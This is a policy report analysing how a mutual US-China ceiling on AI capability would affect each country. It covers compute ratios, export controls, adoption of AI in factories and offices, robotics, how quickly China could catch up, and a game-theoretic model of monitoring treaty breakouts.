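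Rented chips matter because China makes so few of its own. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, a ratio of 50 to 1. Much of the difference between that ratio and 9 to 1 comes from American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or use remotely. The success of Kimi K3 drew attention to legal rentals, and by August an American agency was mapping them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). A rule issued in November closed that route, according to Rhodium Group.

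The United States has nine times as much compute as China, but its models are only a few months ahead. One reason is that a country with few chips can concentrate them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls can hamper a whole AI industry much more easily than a single training run. A Chinese developer can gather enough chips to train one excellent model but may then struggle to run it for millions of customers. Another reason is that knowledge spreads, so the follower can learn some of what the leader discovered without repeating the experiments.

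### Forethought's case that compute matters more than months

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, Parrack asks whether the United States could deliberately run its AI research below full speed and stay ahead of China. Parrack thinks it could, partly because going at full speed has led to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, which have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A rival who steals a model's weights can also close most of a short lead overnight, and a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

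Companies can use compute to speed up research by running more experiments at once and using more AI systems as researchers. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Each addition of parallel work speeds up research by less, so Parrack estimates that the American company does research only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and at that rate four times the compute would give roughly twice the speed.

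The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with about 29% of its own compute (1 divided by 3.5) and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers.

Countries can also use compute to run AI systems as workers. If the United States and China have equally good models, nine times the compute would give the United States about nine times as many AI workers in offices, laboratories and the armed forces. Parrack thinks the ratio could be even higher. If China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, an American developer can keep up by using the same 0.5 units. The United States, with 9 units in total, then has 8.5 left for other work, while China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American developers each used 0.5 units for research, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

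Parrack raises three objections.

The Chinese government could order its companies to pool their compute, whereas American companies compete with one another and antitrust law limits what they can share. Parrack's figures partly answer this concern. Parrack estimates that if China devoted half of its compute to one research project, each leading American developer could match it with a small fraction of its own. The fraction may not be so small for some companies. With American compute at 9 units to China's 1, a company with 2 units would need a quarter of its compute, though it could still spare that much.

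**Export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly.** This is a more serious problem, because the argument depends on the ratio staying high. Rhodium Group modeled a scenario where Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through American cloud providers. The ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027, then falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how well China does at making chips. At 3 to 1 the United States would still have more AI workers, but if its compute were split among its largest developers, a pooled Chinese project could have more than any one of them.

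**The United States might misjudge the pace and fall behind.** With 1.9 times the research speed, an American company three months behind could catch up in a little over three months. This calculation assumes that both companies have equally good AI researchers, but by then the Chinese company would have better ones. If AI does most of the research, the country in front may pull away even with fewer chips. Parrack's argument is therefore safest while humans still do much of the research, and becomes riskier as AI gets closer to full self-improvement.

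### What a mutual ceiling would leave

A ceiling that binds both countries changes Parrack's argument, which assumes that the competition continues. Faster research would still help the United States reach the limit first, but the speed advantage would matter little once both countries were there. Developers could use it to make the permitted models cheaper or more reliable, if the agreement allowed that, and to work on safety.

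If companies could still run as many copies of a model as they liked, the American advantage in AI workers would remain. It could become more important, because two countries with equally good models would differ mainly in how many copies they could run.

The value of the American lead would depend on how high the ceiling is. Under the low limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, nine times the compute would mean nine times as much of the AI that people had in about 2025, which would be useful but would hardly decide a contest between great powers. At Plan A's level, where each copy can match a top human expert, it would be like having nine times as many experts. In this respect, the United States would keep more of its advantage under a high ceiling than under a low one. However, Plan A's permits for compute and robots would reduce that advantage, depending on how governments divided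 them.

Falling behind by accident would matter much less under a mutual ceiling, because China could not pull far ahead without cheating. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) holds that an American slowdown would require China to show restraint in return. A binding agreement would provide that restraint if inspectors could verify it.

One reason to think the United States would not keep all of its lead in computing power is that American chips also run Chinese models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American computing infrastructure helps those models spread. If both countries offered equally good models, an American cloud company would earn money from running either, but running the Chinese one would bring its developer users and influence.

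American companies buy so many chips partly because they expect to build better models. If a ceiling lowered the profits they could hope for, they would probably order fewer, and the nine-to-one American lead in computing power would shrink even if China built nothing. They might instead keep buying chips to serve more customers. Nobody can know which effect would be stronger until the ceiling's terms are clear, so it would be a mistake to treat the lead as permanent.

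### When limits fall hardest on the country with more chips

A ceiling needs a rule that inspectors can check, and the choice of rule could affect the balance between the United States and China more than the capability level it is meant to produce.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit a single training run to 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that rate, 1,000 of them would finish the largest permitted run in about a month. They would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices, which many Chinese companies could afford. A country with a thousand times as many chips could train more models at once, but not a larger one. Such a limit would make most of the American advantage in training useless but would not reduce the American advantage in serving customers.

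Limits on the chips themselves can work very differently. The table applies four simple rules to Parrack's ratio of 9 units of compute in the United States to 1 in China. The rules are illustrations and do not come from any proposal.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on chips | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Each country shuts down half its chips | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 |
| Neither country may have more than 9 units, and China builds up to 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
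| Neither country may have more than 2 units | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |

If both countries cut their chips by the same percentage, the United States keeps its lead, although it gives up nine times as many chips as China. Limiting both to the same total would eliminate that lead, because the United States would have to shut down 7 of its 9 units while China gave up nothing and could still double its supply. An American government would see this as unilateral disarmament, and it would be largely right.

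A cap on how companies use their compute is less restrictive than a ceiling on capability. Larsen and Dean suggest that developers spend no more than 15% of their compute on capability research, and they estimate that this cap would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year if it began in January 2027. With the same cap in both countries, the United States would have 1.35 units for research and China 0.15, so the ratio would stay at 9 to 1. Negotiators could combine such a cap with a ceiling.

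A ban on making new chips is harder to judge. It would freeze the ratio between the two countries' computing power, so it would help whichever country was otherwise going to lose ground. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% in 2027. A ban would help China if that trend continued, but it would help the United States if Chinese production grew fast enough to narrow the gap.

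### Chinese chips and the length of the agreement

According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips, gets fewer usable chips from its process than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, and those chips perform worse. The most advanced production requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and developing them took enormous effort. China also cannot yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Anthropic. The AI Futures Project expects China to take many years to catch up.

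A ceiling could last many years, and the ratio could change a lot in that time. Rhodium Group's second set of scenarios assumes that Washington enforces its controls strictly, which doubles the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese chipmakers do badly and falls to 5 if they do well. Most of that range depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve, which an agreement on AI capability would not normally restrict.

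Rhodium Group's estimates end in 2030. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute kept falling at the rate in its optimistic scenario for China, from 12 to 5 in three years, the two countries would have equal compute around the end of 2035. This is a very rough extrapolation, but the date is close to when Plan A's scenario stops raising the ceiling for about five years. The United States could therefore enter the pause, and the next stage of the competition, with little or no advantage in compute.

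The timing of the American lead may be the best argument that a ceiling would hurt the United States more than China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project forecast that the decisive acceleration would come in 2027 and 2028, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was still struggling. On that forecast, a race would reach its most important point when the American compute lead was near its greatest. A ten-year agreement would delay that point until a time when the lead might be gone.

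The argument holds only if the acceleration comes soon, compute decides who wins it, and the winner stays in control of what it builds. If the acceleration would have come only after Chinese chipmakers had caught up, the United States would lose little by waiting. Tight export controls would also slow China's chipmakers during a ceiling, but China would have good reason to ask the United States to lift them as part of the deal.

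## Chinese strengths in manufacturing and adoption

To benefit from AI models that have stopped improving, a country needs more than compute. Its companies also have to connect the models to machines, business records and daily routines, and many analysts expect China to do this faster and in more places than the United States. If they are right, China would keep that advantage under a ceiling on AI capability.

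### Why equal models would favor wide use

What a country gains from AI depends on how useful the models are and how many workplaces use them. In an invented example, each country has 100 workplaces, and 50 American and 55 Chinese ones use AI. The best American model is worth 12 units a year to each workplace that uses it, and the best Chinese model is worth 10, so the United States gains 600 units a year and China gains 550. If a common ceiling then stops American models at 12 and Chinese developers catch up, China gains 660 units a year while the United States still gains 600.

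Graylin expects something similar even without a treaty. He argues that when good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage shifts from whoever builds the best one to whoever deploys AI most effectively across an economy. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that frontier capability brings a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. A ceiling would prevent the United States from gaining a lasting advantage through frontier capability.

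The example assumes that the models become equal, which would not happen under a freeze in place. With American models held at 12 and Chinese ones at 10, the United States would stay ahead by 600 to 550. The example also assumes that China keeps using AI in more workplaces, but neither country can go above 100. If a ceiling lasted until nearly every workplace that could use AI had it, the speed of adoption would no longer matter, and the result would depend on the size of each country's economy and the kind of work its people do. Fast adoption would therefore help China most in the early years of an agreement.

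### Ding's theory of adoption and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made a detailed historical case that power shifts toward the country that most widely spreads *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity and computers. These technologies have uses across the economy, they combine well with other inventions, and engineers can keep improving them for a long time. Many scholars have instead assumed that a country gains power by inventing such a technology or by dominating the fast-growing industries around it. Ding told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that having the most brilliant Silicon Valley matters less than having the best channels from it to places like Iowa City, where Ding grew up.

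In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding tests this idea against three industrial revolutions (discussed in Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). In Britain, trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, who took machinery into many industries. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding attributes these successes largely to training systems that produced many ordinary engineers, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees.

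Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, finds the history persuasive but doubts that governments can act on it, since a general-purpose technology may take decades to raise productivity. With such a delay, a ten-year agreement on a ceiling could end before a Chinese lead in adoption had changed the balance between the two economies. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. If it did, a country would need fewer engineers to adopt it, and the American lead in compute would matter more.

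A ceiling also makes the theory harder to apply, because Ding's definition includes continual improvement. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all got much better while businesses were adopting them. Under a ceiling, engineers could still make AI cheaper and fit it to new uses, but the models would not become more capable. None of Ding's cases involves a technology whose improvement governments deliberately stopped.

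The theory also has a limited scope. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it applies mainly to long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. It would give little guidance to a government that fears cyberattacks next year. In a reply to the reviewers, Ding also wrote that the United States is well positioned to adopt AI more widely than China. Anyone who uses the theory to argue that a ceiling would favor China has to show that Ding is wrong about the current position of the United States.

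### What the Chinese figures measure

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan reports conflicting answers from several people, including Chinese experts in law and policy, on whether the percentages apply to the six areas or to the whole economy.

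Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the targets are close to impossible but that this hardly matters, because such plans mainly show officials and investors what the leadership will reward. After a 2017 plan, a Beijing police bureau bought AI software to track people on security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (then about $1.3 billion) into a fund for AI companies. Sheehan thinks much of this spending was wasteful, but the plan did speed up the industry. More detailed plans have also followed AI Plus. The manufacturing plan, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, sets a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

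Official reports of AI use vary widely. In December 2026 China's planning agency put AI's penetration of key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Four months earlier, Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) ("Already in use at over 30% of manufacturers") reported that just over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) used AI. The two figures can both be correct only if they measure different things. The share of manufacturers is easier to interpret, but it counts a factory that uses AI to inspect one product the same as a factory that has rebuilt its whole production line around AI.

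China has a clear lead in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 in 2025, 59% of the world total. American factories installed almost 38,500, which gives China a lead of about nine to one, roughly the same as the American lead in compute. In China, electronics companies installed 96,400 of the robots, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

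These figures count new machines in a single year. Many industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no advanced AI, so the figures are a better measure of automation, and perhaps of the opportunity to use AI, than of AI use itself. China also has an enormous number of factory workers, which lowers its number of robots per worker. Industrial Automation India, reprinting the federation's figures, reports 166 robots per 10,000 workers in China, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. The United States ranks eighth in the world by that measure, ahead of China. Robots per worker is a better measure than total installations of how far a country's factories have already changed, but a worse measure of how much the country can produce.

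**Humanoid robots.** Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, announced that it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress, published by Brookings. Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, reports that several Chinese manufacturers have passed 1,000 (Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*). Some have contracts with carmakers such as BYD and Geely. But the robots built are not necessarily doing useful work, and Unitree's 5,000 would be equal to only about 1.4% of the number of industrial robots China installed that year.

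**Electricity.** China added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. Capacity is the most that power plants can produce at any moment, and average output is lower, partly because solar panels produce nothing at night. If the new plants ran at a fifth of their capacity on average, they would supply about 108 gigawatts. Chan cites a forecast that American data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. On these assumptions, the plants China built in one year could supply more than twice the power those data centers would need. However, China cannot use this advantage for AI until it has enough chips.

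**Open-weight models.** On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Graylin counted more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family and over 180,000 models that other developers had built from it. Xinhua counted 10 billion downloads of all Chinese open-weight models, including duplicates. These totals can't be converted into numbers of users, because a company's servers may download the same model many times and a single downloaded copy may serve millions of people.

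The downloads do show that developers abroad choose Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Such use gives Chinese developers influence but little direct income, and Airbnb gets the productivity gain. Chan notes that American AI companies are far more successful at earning revenue from their models. Popularity abroad is therefore weak evidence that Chinese businesses are better at using AI.

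### Signs that China lags in adoption

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), Ding argues that analysts focus too much on a country's inventions and too little on whether its businesses adopt them. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), Ding compares China to the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country. One study of nine areas of technology ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering inventions and last at spreading them through the economy.

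Ding found that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to information technology, 67 places below the United States. China also had fewer places to train AI engineers. Ding counted 29 Chinese universities in 2020–21 with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and 159 in the United States.

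Some of this evidence is getting old. China's robot installations have since reached record levels, and many more Chinese universities may now meet Ding's standard. The technology index also covers the general population, so poor rural access lowers China's rank even if coastal factories are well equipped. Sheehan disagrees with Ding about the past as well, and thinks China has been very good at adopting technology for about 20 years, from better manufacturing methods to mobile internet services.

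Sheehan nevertheless leans toward expecting AI Plus to disappoint. Earlier plans worked because local governments had plenty of money and investors followed their lead. Government revenue has since fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Fitting AI into a factory or a large company also takes skilled staff and a lot of trial and error, whereas a restaurant in the 2010s could join a delivery app with little effort.

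Sheehan made that assessment in September 2025, and some conditions have improved since. Chan mentions a new national venture capital fund of $138 billion with robotics among its main targets. Even if government money is short, richer cities such as Shenzhen can test new uses, and private companies elsewhere can copy the profitable ones. Sheehan gives China a decent chance of adopting AI widely over five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States, but would credit that success more to an economic recovery, cheaper technology and determined entrepreneurs than to the plan.

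#### Personal and business use

Surveys of individuals do not show a Chinese lead. According to China Innovation Watch, 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, up from 17.6% a year earlier. In the United States, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 54.6% of working-age adults used it. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind, but the Chinese percentage includes children and retired people. If 65% of Chinese people were of working age and they made up 85% of users, about 56% of working-age people in China would use generative AI, roughly the same share as in the United States.

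How often people use AI also matters, and Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) found that chatbot use in China was broad but shallow. The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but notes that people who use adapted versions of open-weight models are hard to count.

Business use is harder to compare. The Chinese figures come from a government that has made AI adoption a national goal, and Sheehan cites a review that called state-owned companies' use of DeepSeek "shallow, narrow, and slow". Software is a particular weakness. Xinhua describes a government-backed project in the city of Jinan to fix common problems with industrial software, including poor usability and a weak understanding of what factories need. Companies that keep records in outdated or incompatible systems have trouble connecting even an excellent model to them.

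#### Chips to run the models

BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) notes that export restrictions have kept compute scarce in China. The Chinese government put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so this capacity equals roughly 2.2 million Nvidia H100s, if the government counts operations the way Nvidia does.

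Chinese developers have responded by making models cheaper to run. Many of their models activate only part of the network for each piece of text, and some store numbers less precisely to save memory. These methods let China do more with each chip, but American companies can adopt many of them, and the models' designs are often public. Chinese chipmakers have also raised their share of the home market to about 41%.

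### Factories, services, software and science

A ceiling would affect each part of the economy differently, so China could gain on the United States in some industries and fall further behind in others.

China is most likely to get more from the same models in its **factories**. It has more factories than the United States and installs far more robots. Its engineers also often work close to the factory that will use the machine they are building. Sheehan expects this proximity to speed up testing and repair. Chan adds that the suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric motors for cars and phones can also supply robot makers. American companies such as Google DeepMind build some of the best AI models for robots but may struggle to produce robots in large numbers.

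How much China gains from its factories also depends on the level of the ceiling. AI of about 2025's ability can inspect products, predict when a machine will break and plan deliveries, but it cannot give a humanoid robot the skill to replace most assembly workers. Under the low ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, China might gain much less than the robot figures suggest.

It is less clear which country has the advantage in **services**. China is ahead in consumer services, because its leading AI companies also own the apps that hundreds of millions of people use to shop, pay and travel. Asia Society describes these apps as ready-made channels for spreading AI, while American platforms are more fragmented. When an AI agent called Clawdbot became popular in January 2026, Alibaba's cloud division offered services for it within days.

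The United States probably has the advantage in offices. Graylin cites World Bank figures in which AI could affect more than 60% of American workers' jobs but only about 40% of Chinese ones. He gives them as a warning about unemployment, but they also suggest that American businesses could save more labor. Japan, one of Ding's cases, was excellent at making electronics but fell behind because computers did not transform its service industries enough. China could have the same problem if it used AI very well in factories but poorly in offices.

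**Software** favors the United States more clearly. American companies have more compute to run coding agents, and many of their customers already keep their work in modern cloud systems. China is trying to close the gap with its AI Plus Software plan, issued in October 2026. The plan aims to put AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies and produce 100 flagship AI agents by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). These are again targets, and installing a platform doesn't guarantee that programmers will produce more.

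**Science** could favor either country. The State Council put it first among the six areas of AI Plus, and many of the people Sheehan respects most think it is AI's most promising use. Sheehan admits not knowing what holds that use back. If the obstacle is universities' rules, official encouragement could help Chinese scientists a great deal. If it is a shortage of compute, the United States has an advantage because it has more, though Chan warns that American universities can get far less than the companies have. If today's models are not good enough at research, a low ceiling would hold back both countries, and AI Plus could do little about it.

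### A factory task and an office task

A rough calculation shows how the same model could help one country more in factories and the other more in offices. It uses robot installations from 2025, but the number of jobs and the work each chip can do are invented. In the calculation, China has the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s and the United States has nine times as many.

Suppose the ceiling allows a model that can use a robot arm and a camera to reliably do a factory worker's job of taking metal parts from a bin and loading them into a machine. Suppose also that each country has 500,000 places where this would be useful. If every new robot went to this job, China could fill those places in less than a year and a half, while the United States would need 13 years. If one chip can control ten robots, 50,000 chips would be enough for either country.

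An insurance employee reads a claim, checks it against the customer's policy and writes a decision. Software that does this work can run in a data center, without any new machine in the office. If one chip can run ten AI workers and each country sets aside a tenth of its compute for such jobs, the United States could run about 20 million AI workers and China about 2.2 million.

| | United States | China |
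|---|---|---|
| Years to install 500,000 robots at the 2025 rate | 13 | 1.4 |
| Share of national compute needed to control them | 0.3% | 2% |
| AI office workers, using 10% of national compute | 20 million | 2.2 million |

The robots would use only about 2% of China's compute, so compute does not limit their use in factories. The United States is limited by its supply of robots and of people who can install them and redesign production. American companies could ease the robot shortage by importing more. Foreign manufacturers installed about 159,000 robots in China in 2025, four times as many as American factories installed from all suppliers, so the world's robot makers could supply a much larger American market. Finding enough skilled installers might take longer.

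Compute limits the office task, and it limits China first. But more chips stop helping once AI is doing all the work worth giving it. If engineers learned to run 100 AI workers on each chip, China could run 22 million. If each country had work for only 20 million, the United States would gain nothing from being able to run ten times that many. In that case, efficiency improvements would help China more, if the agreement allowed them.

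The factory example also depends on a model that can do the job. Fixed robot arms make a limited set of movements in a space engineers have arranged for them. Chen thinks humanoid robots are much further from being useful, partly because their hands lack human dexterity and today's leading models learned mostly from text. A robot on a busy production line has to judge distances, predict where moving objects will go and avoid hazards in real time.

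### What China would give up

China's robot industry has a great deal to gain from better AI. Chen expects frontier progress and adoption to strengthen each other. A model that understood the physical world could solve many of the problems that keep humanoids out of factories. China could then use its suppliers, price competition and many manufacturers to build them by the million, as it did with solar panels and electric cars. Chen suggests the technical problems might take five to ten years to solve. A ceiling that began soon could halt progress during those years.

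Suppose that, in the invented workplaces from earlier in this section, a race without any catastrophe improves American models from 12 units of value per workplace to 20 and Chinese models from 10 to 17. With AI in 50 American workplaces and 55 Chinese ones, the United States would gain 1,000 units and China 935. A common ceiling at 12 would reduce these gains to 600 and 660. The United States would give up 400 units and China 275, which would move China from slightly behind to slightly ahead. People who say a ceiling favors China have this result in mind.

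But better models may also let AI do work it could not do before. If the next advances are in robotics, AI might spread to 80 Chinese workplaces and 60 American ones. The race would then be worth 1,360 units to China and 1,200 to the United States. Under the same ceiling, China would give up 700 units and the United States 600, so China's lead would shrink from 160 to 60.

China's electricity supply would also be a bigger advantage in a race than under a ceiling, especially if China could make enough chips. American developers already complain that they cannot get power quickly enough for new data centers. A ceiling would reduce demand for training, which is one of the main reasons developers need so much electricity, although running more copies of existing models would still use a lot.

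An agreement could protect some of China's gains from robotics. The draft by Scher and colleagues permits some safe uses of AI, which might include a model that only loads parts into machines. A model that could work in any factory would be much closer to general AI and might need more training than the draft allows. Plan A's higher ceiling should allow many of the abilities robots need, but its permits for robots would restrict an industry in which China is far ahead. A Chinese government that expects most of its benefit from AI to come through machines would have reason to study the rules on robots as closely as the limit on models.

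## Catching up and cheating under a ceiling

Chinese developers could legally close the gap with American ones under a common ceiling, but could do so only by cheating under a freeze in place. The loss to the United States in either case depends on catch-up time, the number of months China would need to reach the level at which American developers had stopped.

### A six-month gap under two kinds of ceiling

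Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own with models six months ahead, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan uses 12 months for the same lead, to allow for knowledge spillover slowing down as the follower gets closer.

In Gan's model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds some progress every month, and spillover closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. Spillover is therefore fast while the leader is far ahead and slow once there is little left to copy. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is:

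ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that spillover closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from spillover divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. With a six-month lead, catching up takes 12 months if u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13%.

If the gap is 100 points, Chinese developers would start by closing nearly 17 points a month. At that pace they would catch up in six months, but their progress would slow. They would still be 59 points behind after three months, 31 after six and 12 after nine, and they would gain fewer than four points in the last month.

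The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the size of the lead from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for domestic regulation, then calculated how much spillover they imply. In Gan's full model, where better AI also speeds up research, spillover initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured the real share for China. If it were 41%, catching up would take 7.6 months. With no spillover, it would take six months, the same as the estimate by Scher and colleagues.

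The length of the agreement matters as much as the catch-up time. On the 12-month path, the United States would keep an average of 37% of its original lead during a one-year common ceiling, but only about 7% during a five-year one.

A freeze would keep China 100 points behind the United States until it ended. If China expected to catch up eventually, a one-year freeze would be a minor delay, but a ten-year freeze would deprive it of most of a decade at the frontier. If China would have stayed six months behind without a freeze, even a ten-year freeze would not worsen its position relative to the United States.

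Neither kind of ceiling could last long if it bound only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest competitor would catch up in a couple of years.

### The same gap, but less time to respond

Under the agreement in Gan's model, both countries pause capability research but continue safety research, and the gap between them stays the same. Gan calls the countries only "the leader" and "the follower", and this report uses them for the United States and China. The pause begins when the leader's AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning and is meant to last 36 months.

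Either country could attempt a breakout, a secret advance past the limit. If China did, the United States would have until China reached the American level to find out and resume its own development. This response window equals China's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting, and is 12 months on the first day.

The window then shrinks, because both countries keep adding chips while they obey the agreement. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the same share of chips can do research twice as fast after a year. A secret program that starts later therefore has more computing power to close the same gap. After one year, China's catch-up time falls to 8.61 months, and after two years it falls to 5.74 months.

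A freeze would therefore preserve the American lead in capability, but that lead would amount to a much shorter head start when the agreement ended. Without any spillover, a developer with as much compute as the leader could close the original gap in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, but would need only 1.2 months after two years.

The window shrinks faster when the two countries add more chips, so Plan A's compute permits should slow the shrinking, although Gan does not model this.

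The United States would not necessarily lose if China drew level. Gan also simulated a Chinese breakout on the first day, with the United States waiting out all 36 months. China passed the American level, but American developers still reached the model's finish line first, in month 39.6, because the follower in this calibration does research at only 13% of the leader's speed when both have equally good AI. So a breakout would hurt the United States only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because China could use it before either country reached the finish line.

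### What it takes to deter a breakout

Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, and cheap enough that both countries still want the agreement. Gan measures the quality of monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of discovering the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw).

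A country that cheats and gets caught ends up in a race, because its rival resumes development. With the payoffs from "What it means for one country to lose more", a race is worth R = 1.0, a breakout that nobody catches in time T = 3.2, and mutual restraint C = 2.5. Cheating does not pay as long as:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

This is the *deterrence condition*. The symbol ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it equals ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.383. If the window is half as long, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

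Each country also has to pay for the monitoring out of what it gains by avoiding a race. If η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, a country will join only if:

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

This is the *participation condition*. Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The Chinese catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

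| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after monitoring (race = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

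The monitoring cost of 27 is illustrative, like the payoffs, and the date is very sensitive to both. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A two-month delay in restarting development would move the date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The finding that the window shrinks while the visible gap stays the same is more useful than the exact dates. Even a date twice as late as Gan's would come well before the end of Plan A's five-year pause. However, that pause would begin at a higher level of AI, so the dates do not carry over directly.

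Gan's standard of deterrence is also lower than many governments would accept. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That would deter a country that goes by average payoffs, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that insisted on at least an even chance of catching its rival would need 0.0578 findings a month, which is already slightly more than either country would pay for on the first day.

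The threat to resume development has to be believable too. Gan reran the game with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a full-speed race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With those risks, a country that discovered a breakout would prefer to keep waiting, since joining the race would probably be fatal. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. After about six months of safety research, racing would be survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement would hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

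### The country that expects to lose has more reason to cheat

Gan's main example divides control equally, but a leader would probably expect more than half. Gan therefore tested several divisions, keeping each side's share of control the same in a pause as in a race.

| American share of control | Critical window (months) | Last date the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.39 | month 25.7 |
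| 50% | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| 55% | 8.94 | month 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.15 | month 2.9 |

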